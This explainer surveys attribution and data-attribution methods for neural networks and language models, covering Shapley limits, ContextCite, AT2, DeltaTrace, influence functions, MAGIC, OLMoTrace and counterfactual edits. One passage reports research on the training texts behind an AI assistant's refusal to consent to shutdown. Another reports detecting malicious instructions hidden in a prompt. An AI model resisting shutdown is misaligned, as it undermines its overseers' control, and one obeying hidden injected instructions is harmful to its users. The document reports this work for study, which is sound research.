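p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin is right half the time for each behaviour (½ + ½), and always answering "rises" is right every time for one and never for the other (1 + 0). No method of guessing from the scores can get a total above 1. The same limit holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "reacts to this feature" and "doesn't react".

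The core of the proof needs only one input. Take x = 1 with a baseline of 0. Completeness then forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the method. Here are three networks that follow straight lines between the values shown:

| Network | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Score | Near x = 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | rises with x |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | falls as x rises |
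| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | rises with x |

A and B have the same score but behave in opposite ways near x = 1, while A and C have different scores but behave identically there. If a network is rich enough, its output can vary between the baseline and the input in a way that produces any score. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs, because the proof can use networks in which the other inputs have no effect.

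The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong for any particular network. It also doesn't apply if we know more about the network, such as that it is linear. The scores still account for how the output differs from the baseline, but people often draw stronger conclusions from them. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

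Because p and q refer to the least favourable networks, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether scores are more reliable for typical networks. In the first of two tests, they proved that for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method was clearly better than guessing on the images.

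Their way round the problem is to state the question precisely and then run the network on changed inputs. To find out whether a feature matters, one tries n random values of it and checks whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the feature can change by up to δ, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, then

chance of detecting a real effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

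With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For comparison, Bilodeau and colleagues drew 500 sets of features and 100 baseline examples to estimate the SHAP scores of one input. But the direct test needs many more runs when features have to change together. Ten features require about 20,000 runs to reach 90% detection, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

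Practitioners had noticed this confusion before there was a theorem about it. In early 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported that popular methods often disagreed about which features mattered most for the same prediction, and that practitioners had no agreed way to choose between them. Monke and colleagues later found the same kind of disagreement, with large gaps between RENTT's scores and those of LIME and SHAP.

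### What removal leaves behind

For XOR, "off" is an ordinary input value, but most data have no such value. Blacking out a square makes a photograph unusual, and setting the age to zero in an adult's medical record pairs a newborn's age with an adult's blood pressure. The network still produces an output for such inputs, but it wasn't trained on them. A large score may therefore reflect how unusual the altered input is rather than how important the missing part was.

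Integrated gradients doesn't avoid this, because the line from the baseline to the input passes through half-strength inputs. For text, the points along the line are mixtures of a word's vector and a blank, and these mixtures don't correspond to any word.

Deleting whole sentences from a prompt leaves readable text but can change its meaning. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. The middle sentence's score then includes the effect of a false statement about John that was not in the original prompt.

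### ContextCite

ContextCite is the name of a method for finding the passages in a prompt that led a language model to a particular statement. It resembles LIME, with sentences as the features:

1. Keep the model's answer fixed, and make 32 or more shortened versions of the prompt. Each sentence of the supplied text stays in a given version with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on every version and record the probability p of the same answer.
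3. Fit a linear model to the results, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ c + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The fit includes a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. The remaining weights are the scores. The logarithm is there because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear model's output can be any number.

In one example, the prompt contained 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica. Two of them accounted for nearly the whole effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. The method suits cases like this, where the answer depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed then grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles it.

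To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed new random sets of sentences, predicted the effect of each removal by adding up the scores, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. This correlation measures causal faithfulness, but only for changes that remove sentences. They also measured how far the answer's probability fell without the top-scoring sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, attention, textual similarity and single removals. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later reported correlations for Llama 3 8B of 0.97 for questions about Wikipedia articles, 0.94 for news summaries and 0.87 for questions that require several documents.

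Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by hiding malicious instructions in the supplied text. When an attack changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

The linear model has trouble when several passages contain the same information, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues list as a likely failure. Suppose ten passages all state a fact and any one of them is enough for the answer, as in the "at least one input is on" network. Only one random version in 1,024 lacks all ten, so 32 versions have a 3% chance of revealing that the passages matter. Even with unlimited runs, a linear fit gives each passage a score of 1/512, compared with 1/10 for the Shapley value and 0 for single removal. This matters when people use ContextCite on search results, which often repeat each other.

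### Attention weights and cheaper scores

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway, and they seem to show which parts of the input it used. But in 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance and can often be changed a great deal without changing the output. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that gradients predicted the effect of setting an attention weight to zero better than the weights themselves did. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that whether attention explains an output depends on what one expects from an explanation. Later evidence supports a middle position, in which the reliability of attention depends on how one combines the heads. In the ContextCite experiments, attention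 averaged over all heads worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so the plain average isn't reliable. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) showed that a weighted average can be, if one learns the weight of each head from the effects of actually removing parts of the input. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using the attention weights of all 1,152 heads.

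The method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, gives every attention head a coefficient θ:

score of a passage = sum over all heads of θ × (attention that the answer's tokens give the passage)

Some heads attend to the passage that the answer comes from, while others attend to seemingly unrelated words. To find the coefficients θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random removals in each of 2,000 examples and chose the values that best predicted the effects. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

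AT2's scores were about as good as those of a ContextCite-style fit with many removals, even when the training examples came from a general collection instead of the task at hand. This makes AT2 a very good choice for someone who has many answers to check, but not for someone who has only ten. AT2 also needs access to the model's attention weights, which providers of closed models don't offer.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without such access. The method trains a separate network on recorded prompts and responses to recognise which sentences belong together, then uses it to train a small network that picks out the relevant prompt sentences. Scoring a new answer requires no calls to the language model. However, the scores are based on patterns in text.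 If two sentences in a prompt both fit the answer, a network given only the text cannot directly determine which one the model used. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational, not causal.

How many runs does a reliable answer take? Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give the first precise result. Removing each of n tokens separately takes n runs. They proved that one can estimate all n removal effects to within an error of about ε with a number of runs proportional to

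√log(1/ε) / ε

This formula doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also proved that no method that treats the model as a certain kind of black box can do better by more than a constant factor.

The method weakens passages gradually instead of deleting them. The gradient gives the exact effect of the first small step, and random probes estimate how the gradient changes as the weakening continues. The guarantee holds only if these corrections shrink quickly enough from one order to the next, a condition called stability. There is no agreed way to weaken part of a prompt, and not every way satisfies this condition.

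So far this is mainly a theoretical advance. With the constants in the proof, reaching an error of about 0.01 takes more than 30,000 runs, which is worthwhile only for extremely long prompts. Liaw and colleagues tried the method on one prompt of 12 passages with a billion-parameter model. The estimated corrections shrank, but they point out that removing the 12 passages one at a time may well have been faster.

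### Long reasoning and long conversations

Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, and attributions can mislead when they score the input's effect on only one part of that text. Suppose a model reads a biography and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we hold the first sentence fixed and score the input's effect on the second, the biography may score near zero because the model can compute the age from the first sentence, even though the biography affected the age indirectly by supplying the birth year.

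One solution is to trace the answer backwards in stages. *Tokengeist* (2026), from researchers at Brown University and Microsoft Research, first attributes a statement to earlier turns of a conversation, then attributes those turns to what came before them, and so on. Its benchmark contains 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, with dependencies up to 17 steps deep. Methods that process the whole conversation at once found 11 to 38% of the true sources, depending on the model, while tracing in stages found 82 to 94%. These percentages measure recall, so they don't count any passages a method returned that played no part in the statement.

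*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) takes a similar approach within a single response. It scores how much each token influences every later one, then averages these scores to get the influence of one sentence on another. Averaging makes the table easier to read, but it can hide the influence of a single decisive word in a long sentence.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, instead score the reasoning and the answer together. They run the model on the original prompt and again with the relevant tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker, and compare the log-probability of the same response. They then divide the difference among the tokens by working backwards through the network. In place of the gradient they use the actual change between the two runs:

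slope of an operation = (change in its output) / (change in its input)

On the XOR network at 1, 1, the sum of the inputs changes by 2. The output of h₁ also changes by 2, a slope of 1, and the output of h₂ changes by 1, a slope of ½. Since h₂ has a weight of −2, the total slope is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so DeltaTrace gives both inputs a score of 0, the same as their Shapley values. Its scores always add up to the measured difference, so you can sum them over a sentence or a document. Words that made the response less likely can get negative scores. But because the scores add up, they have the same problem as in networks A and B. The scores come from comparing the prompt with a masked one, so they are weak evidence of what a small rewording would do.

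Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples with Qwen3-8B. In one test, they masked the highest-scoring tokens step by step and measured how fast the probability of the response fell. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the 13 tasks. An earlier method, FlashTrace, did best on the other three, where the prompt asks for several items at once. The test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because the test uses the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores.

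Tests against marked evidence avoid that overlap. When the answer depended on a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 88% of the relevant tokens on average, compared with 79% for the next best method and 77% for FlashTrace. On questions that required several documents, the older method AttnLRP found all the supporting facts for 87.5% of the questions, compared with 85.4% for DeltaTrace. When a prompt asked for eight items, the tenth of tokens that DeltaTrace scored highest contained only 14% of the evidence, though that was still the best result.

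The costs differ widely:

| Method | Cost of scoring a new answer | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each part separately | one run for every part | none |
| ContextCite | about 32 runs | none |
| AT2 | less than half of one run | about 64,000 runs, once |
| DeltaTrace | two runs and one backward pass | none |
| The method of Rezaee and colleagues | no runs of the language model | training on recorded responses |

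For explaining a few answers from an open model, DeltaTrace is probably the best choice at the moment. ContextCite is still the easiest to interpret, because its scores come directly from removing parts of the input, and anyone can check them with a few more removals.

### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can be relevant, correct and fully consistent with the answer and still score near zero, because the model learned the same fact in training and would have given the same answer without the passage. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three models further on one collection of cybersecurity documents and keeping a second collection aside. They then wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from either collection, and applied four attribution methods before and after the extra training.

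After the training, scores from the three methods that rely on the answer's probability shifted lower. The rankings of the passages also changed, and their agreement with the earlier rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Trinh and colleagues seem too harsh in calling this a failure. They argue that a passage that supports the answer contributes to it whatever the model has learned. But the extra training changed the network, and an explanation of a network should change when the network does, which is also the idea behind the tests with random weights. If the model can now answer without a passage, a low score is correct as a measure of what removing that passage would change.

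A low attribution score for a passage misleads when someone uses it to judge whether the passage supports the answer. A program that drops low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. A person can judge whether a passage supports a statement by reading it, without using the model.

They also used the scores to sort the passages into those the model had learned in training and those it had not. The best method was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This result is harder to dismiss, even though nobody designed these methods for that task. It confirms that a low score can mean either "irrelevant" or "already known", and that you can't tell which from the scores alone.

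Trinh and colleagues also point out that the usual tests favour methods that work by removal, since the tests also remove passages and measure the answer's probability. They instead checked whether the model could still answer correctly. With Qwen3-32B, the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM recovered all of the accuracy gained from the context, while ContextCite's top three recovered 78%. But on the usual tests, ContextCite predicts the effects of random removals better than TracLLM. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt may therefore need a different method from someone who wants to know what shaped the wording of an answer.

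None of these methods can find the origin of a fact that the prompt merely repeats. Finding it requires going back to the model's training documents.

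## What do training examples and comparison cases explain?

When a language model names the author of *The Origin of Species* and the name isn't in the prompt, its answer comes from training. One way to explain where the answer came from is to look for influential training examples, which are texts whose removal before training would have changed the answer.

Similar and typical cases show which inputs the network treats alike. A nearest neighbour is the example closest to the current input by some measure, and a prototype is an example that represents a whole group. A counterfactual example shows how the input would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Similar examples are easy to mistake for influential ones, because a text that resembles the prompt seems a likely source of the answer.

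### Influence on a mean

For example, a model might have a single parameter θ, trained to minimize its average squared distance from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best value is their mean, 4. Without the 10 it would be 2, so removing the 10 changes θ by −2.

Retraining without each example in turn is the most direct way to measure influence, but a language model may have billions of training documents. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017, replace the retraining with a calculation. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive them by giving one example z a small extra weight ε:

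θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

L is the loss on an example and N is the number of examples. With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/N the extra weight cancels the example's normal weight, which removes the example from training.

At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds a slope of ε∇L(z, θ), so the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, since a steep-sided valley holds its lowest point in place more firmly than a shallow one. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, describes this curvature. For a small ε,

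change in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

To get the effect on an output f, one multiplies by the output's sensitivity to the parameters:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying this by −1/N gives the estimated effect of removing the example.

For the mean, let the loss be ½(θ − x)². At θ = 4, the gradient for the number 10 is −6 and the curvature is 1, so the influence is 6. In general, the influence of a number x on a mean μ is x − μ. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the same formula. Multiplying 6 by −¼ gives an estimated change of −1.5 in the mean when 10 is removed from the four numbers, while the true change is −2.

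The estimate is too small because it assumes the mean keeps moving at its initial rate. The exact mean is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and its slope rises from 6 at ε = 0 to about 10.7 at ε = −¼. Reducing the weight on the 10 also reduces the total weight, so each further reduction moves the mean more. This error almost disappears in large datasets. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

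Removing several examples together can cause larger errors. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but the two separate estimates add up to only −1.25. The 3 is below the mean while the 10 is present, so the estimated effect of removing it is an increase. Once the 10 is gone, the 3 is above the mean, and removing it lowers the mean instead.

### The example behind an XOR answer

Suppose we train the XOR network on the four on/off inputs, keeping the neurons h₁ and h₂ fixed and adjusting only the weight on h₂, which starts at 0. The starting network computes x₁ + x₂, which fits every example except (1, 1). The neuron h₂ is off for the other three examples, so training on them alone leaves its weight at 0, and the network outputs 2 for (1, 1). If (1, 1) is included, training moves the weight to −2 and the output becomes 0.

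The example (1, 1) therefore explains where the correct answer came from, but not how the network computes it. Another network, with the formula relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁), gives the same four answers and could have learned them from the same four examples, but its neurons compute different functions.

The influence formula misses this example's effect. The finished network fits (1, 1) perfectly, so the gradient of the loss on that example is zero, and so is its estimated influence. Zero would be correct if one deleted the example and continued training from the finished network, because the weight would stay at −2 and the output wouldn't change.

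### What the estimates approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that this kind of mismatch is common. Influence estimates agreed well with retraining for logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, but poorly for neural networks. They divided the gap into five parts:

- Influence functions describe what happens if training continues from the finished network, but people usually compare them with training from scratch.
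- To make H invertible, researchers add a "damping" term, which also keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from the additional training.
- The formula follows a straight line, as in the case of the mean.
- Programs solve the equations only approximately.

The first three caused most of the gap, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which is how the network would change if one example had a different weight while the parameters and the other predictions stayed close to their current values. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly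 concludes that the estimates predict the effect of a short period of further training and become less accurate as training continues.

This is a good defence of the calculation, but it doesn't support the usual interpretation of the results. When people say a document is the reason for an answer, they normally mean the model would have answered differently if it hadn't been trained on that document.

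### From four examples to a language model

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. The first weight matrix in an MLP layer of the original transformer has about a million weights, so its part of H has about 1.1 trillion entries, while the two tables together have about 4.5 million.

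Computing a gradient for every training text also takes a lot of compute. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work by using each gradient for dozens of outputs and searching only part of the training data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, so they could store the results and reuse them for every new question. Their method, TrackStar, could search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text. It also rescales all gradients to the same length, so its scores rank texts but don't give the size of an effect.

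Researchers have since tried to reduce the computing resources needed even further, for instance by storing gradients in one-bit form (*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, 2026). *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) avoids inverting H by averaging over many nearby parameter settings, but its method has so far been scaled only to about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

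Results from Grosse and colleagues in 2023 suggested that larger models learn from texts in a more abstract way. In one case, they looked for the training passages estimated to have most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, but were about subjects like Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, wants the crew to stay.

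Influence was also spread over many training passages, which suggests that the model was not simply repeating a few of them. A passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer.

These findings have important limits. Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP layers and probably missed more influential passages in the text they did not search. They checked their estimates against the response function from Bae and colleagues rather than by retraining the model. The influence scores also came from a model that had only learned to predict text, while the assistant's reply came from a model with further training.

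### Testing the estimates by retraining

The standard test is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It resembles the test that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for ContextCite, with training examples in place of the sentences in a prompt:

1. Remove a random set of training examples, often 1% of them, retrain the model and record its loss on a test text. Repeat this with many different sets.
2. Predict the effect of each removal by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples.
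3. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, and average it over many test texts.

A score of 1 means the predictions rank all the removals correctly. The test requires hundreds of retrained models, so researchers mostly run it on small networks or on fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score. It first fixes everything random about training, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. The same data then always produce the same model, so one can ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have changed the final output. It doesn't require approximating H or assuming that training reached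 a minimum.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, confirmed the difference with their own programs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and predicted the loss on 50 test texts:

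| Method | What it uses from training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few saved stages | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | the final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC was also tested on a much larger model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly of text related to biosecurity. MAGIC scored each token by its effect on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. This is strong evidence that the scores identify data that matter for a whole subject, but it doesn't show how well they explain a single answer.

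MAGIC still relies on a linear approximation, so it becomes less accurate as more data are removed. It would also give the XOR example (1, 1) a score near zero after long training, because halving that example's weight only slows the approach to −2. The end result changes only if the example is removed entirely.

The method also takes three to five times as much computation to explain a single output as to train the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation per output by tracing weighted combinations of outputs. For 500 outputs from a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters, tracing each one separately gave an LDS of 0.995. The best method scored 0.39 with 50 traces and 0.55 with 100. There is still no method that comes close to MAGIC's accuracy on many outputs with much less computation.

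A near-perfect score applies to a single training run. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect a model's values, reports that MAGIC's scores depend on the order of the training documents, so the researchers repeated the training with several random orders. Anyone who wants to know a document's usual effect on a model should do the same, since a document could appear important only because of its place in the order.

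### What the influential texts contain

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, so researchers need other ways to test influence scores for its original training data. Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The passages chosen by TrackStar, their influence method, raised this probability the most. But BM25, an old search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, was better at finding passages that state the fact.

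These results are compatible, because a passage can state a fact without adding much to what the model has learned from other texts. Another passage can help the model produce the answer without stating the fact, for instance by making a common name or a type of answer more likely. An influential passage is therefore not necessarily evidence that a reader could cite.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They then took the cases that only the model with the full data got right and checked whether the removed sentences were among the ten with the highest influence scores.

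The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the right construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although BM25 found them every time. For facts, the best result was 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia.

The figures for facts may understate how well the methods work. A sentence counted as correct only if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. But when the researchers removed the evidence for a fact, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common. Some of the sentences counted as wrong could have contributed to the model's answer. With one of the better methods, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both.

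Sentences without the construction can also affect accuracy. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues trained 270 small models, each with different groups of sentences removed. They report that removing influential sentences that did not contain the construction lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. However, influence scores can miss groups of sentences that all teach the same thing, because removing any one of them changes little.

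Other results are more negative. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors, incomplete training and, more fundamentally, that changing a model's parameters may not change its behaviour. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, none was best at every task, and simple alternatives were sometimes good enough.

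Part of the difficulty may come from explaining one answer at a time. Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours training texts with similar wording over texts with similar meaning. They instead measure the influence of training texts on a direction in the model's activations that stands for a concept. This seems sensible for someone who wants to explain a general tendency rather than a particular sentence.

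### Why a matching passage is not a cause

A much faster way to connect an answer with training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The program finds the longest runs of tokens in a response that appear word for word in the training data. The developers sort every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The program keeps the runs that are long or made up of unusual tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them with BM25. Processing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

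In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displayed training documents containing the same words. A reader can open one of these documents to check the claim. But if a hundred documents contain the phrase, the model would almost certainly still have written it if any single one had been missing. It might have written the same sentence even if all of them had been missing, because it could have learned the fact from texts that word it differently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

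The absence of a match is not informative either. The scene with Hal had a high influence score but shared little wording with the assistant's reply. Small changes can also hide copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code breaks the matches into short fragments that many documents share. After the renaming, OLMoTrace was much worse at ranking the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

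### Similar and typical cases

One can find examples that a network treats alike by running it on a collection of texts and comparing their activations with those for the current input. The result depends on which layer one compares. In the XOR network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical activations in the hidden layer, so they are each other's nearest neighbours there, but they are not nearest neighbours in the input layer.

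The most typical example can have the least influence. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, and the number closest to it, 3, has an influence of −1, the smallest in size. The least typical number, 10, has the largest influence.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training examples for seven fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, internal activations, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well, but agreement between types was low and varied with the task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that similarity methods that need little compute still work well in some applications because they often agree with the gradient methods about which of two documents matters more. Nearest neighbours can therefore be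 a reasonable way to narrow a search, but they can't replace a test of influence.

Prototypes summarise a dataset instead of explaining one answer. MMD-critic, a method from 2016, chooses prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset, and adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. The method has to compare the network's activations to explain the network, because prototypes chosen by comparing only the raw data don't depend on it. Even then, the prototypes show which examples belong together, but readers have to guess which property they share.

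### Changing a text just enough

A counterfactual example is easier to verify than influence, because one can simply run the network on the changed input. In its ideal form, it is the closest input that gets a different answer:

x′ = the input closest to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

For text, people usually have a language model write the changed version. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited texts to change the answer of DistilBERT, a smaller model that sorted the texts into categories. *FitCF* (2025) gives the editing model more help, with a prompt that contains the text, its current category, words that may have been important for the decision, and examples of earlier edits, and that asks for as few changes as possible. People then run the classifier on the new text to check whether its answer changed,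 because an edit that changes the meaning for a human reader may not change the classifier's answer.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how small a change is with this formula:

closeness = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

The review "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy" has seven words. Replacing "best" with "worst" leaves six of them unchanged, so the closeness, counted in whole words, is 6/7, or 0.86. If the classifier still labels the review "positive", we might also change "unpredictable" to "predictable", which lowers the closeness to 0.71. The study also measures similarity of meaning, since one short word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

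None of this guarantees the smallest possible change, because a language model tries only a few of the possible replacements. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 350,000 ways to replace one word in this review and more than 50 billion ways to replace two.

The smallest change may also be a bad explanation. In the XOR network, raising x₂ from 0 to just above 0.5 is enough to make the output for (1, 0) round to 0, but a half-on input is meaningless if the inputs are switches. In text, a misspelling or a random symbol may happen to change the classifier's answer. This shows that the classifier is fragile but reveals little about how it treats normal reviews. Researchers therefore also ask for natural sentences. For example, the prompts in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) require the edited review to flow coherently.

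However, edits that keep the text natural tend to be larger, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered. If two words changed, each change can be tested separately, but a rewritten paragraph may have too many combinations to try. Changing one word is therefore often more useful than changing ten, even if the resulting sentence is slightly awkward.

Some studies also check whether the edits fall on words that people marked as important, but this measures only plausibility. If a classifier relies on the name of a film studio, the most faithful counterfactual example changes that name and would score badly on this test.

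When a language model writes freely, almost any change to a prompt changes some of the wording, so one must first decide what counts as a different answer. A refusal or a change from yes to no is easy to check, but judging whether two pages of advice differ in a way that matters is much harder.

### When the training data are secret

Counterfactual examples need only the ability to run the model, so they also work for closed models. The other methods need more:

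| Method | What one needs |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in the model's activations | the weights and a collection of texts |
| OLMoTrace | all the training data, but not the weights |
| Influence functions | the weights and the training data |
| MAGIC | the ability to repeat the training run exactly |

Most developers keep their training data secret, even when they release the weights. Quirke and colleagues note that for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, methods like MAGIC work only for fine-tuning that users do themselves.

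Someone who has only a model's weights can still calculate influence scores for their own documents. *Small edits, large models* did this for Llama 3.1 8B with 72 documents. These scores estimate the effect of adding a document to the training data. They can't show that the developer used the document, or rule out that a document outside the collection mattered far more. Searching public web pages has the same problem, because it can find a likely source but can't rule out sources that only the company can see.

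A developer could run the search internally and publish the documents it found. Outsiders could then read those documents, but they couldn't check whether the developer had left out more influential ones.

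## Do explanations help people predict, audit and correct models?

Researchers usually score each family of explanations with a different metric, so they can't tell whether a tree with 94% fidelity is better than a neuron description with a correlation of 0.6. But if people get different explanations of the same model and then attempt the same task, researchers can compare their success rates.

A person with the decision tree can predict the XOR network's output for 1, 1 by looking it up in a leaf. The counterfactual example "changing 1, 0 to 1, 1 turns the output from 1 to 0" also gives the answer. The description of h₂ isn't enough without h₂'s weight. A person who knows only the attribution for 1, 0, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, will probably guess 1, which is wrong even though the scores are correct. The attribution would be the most direct help with a different task, such as deciding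 which input to switch off to turn the output for 1, 0 into 0.

### A head-to-head test on text and tables

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports the first experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's outputs. The experiment used two small networks, one that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

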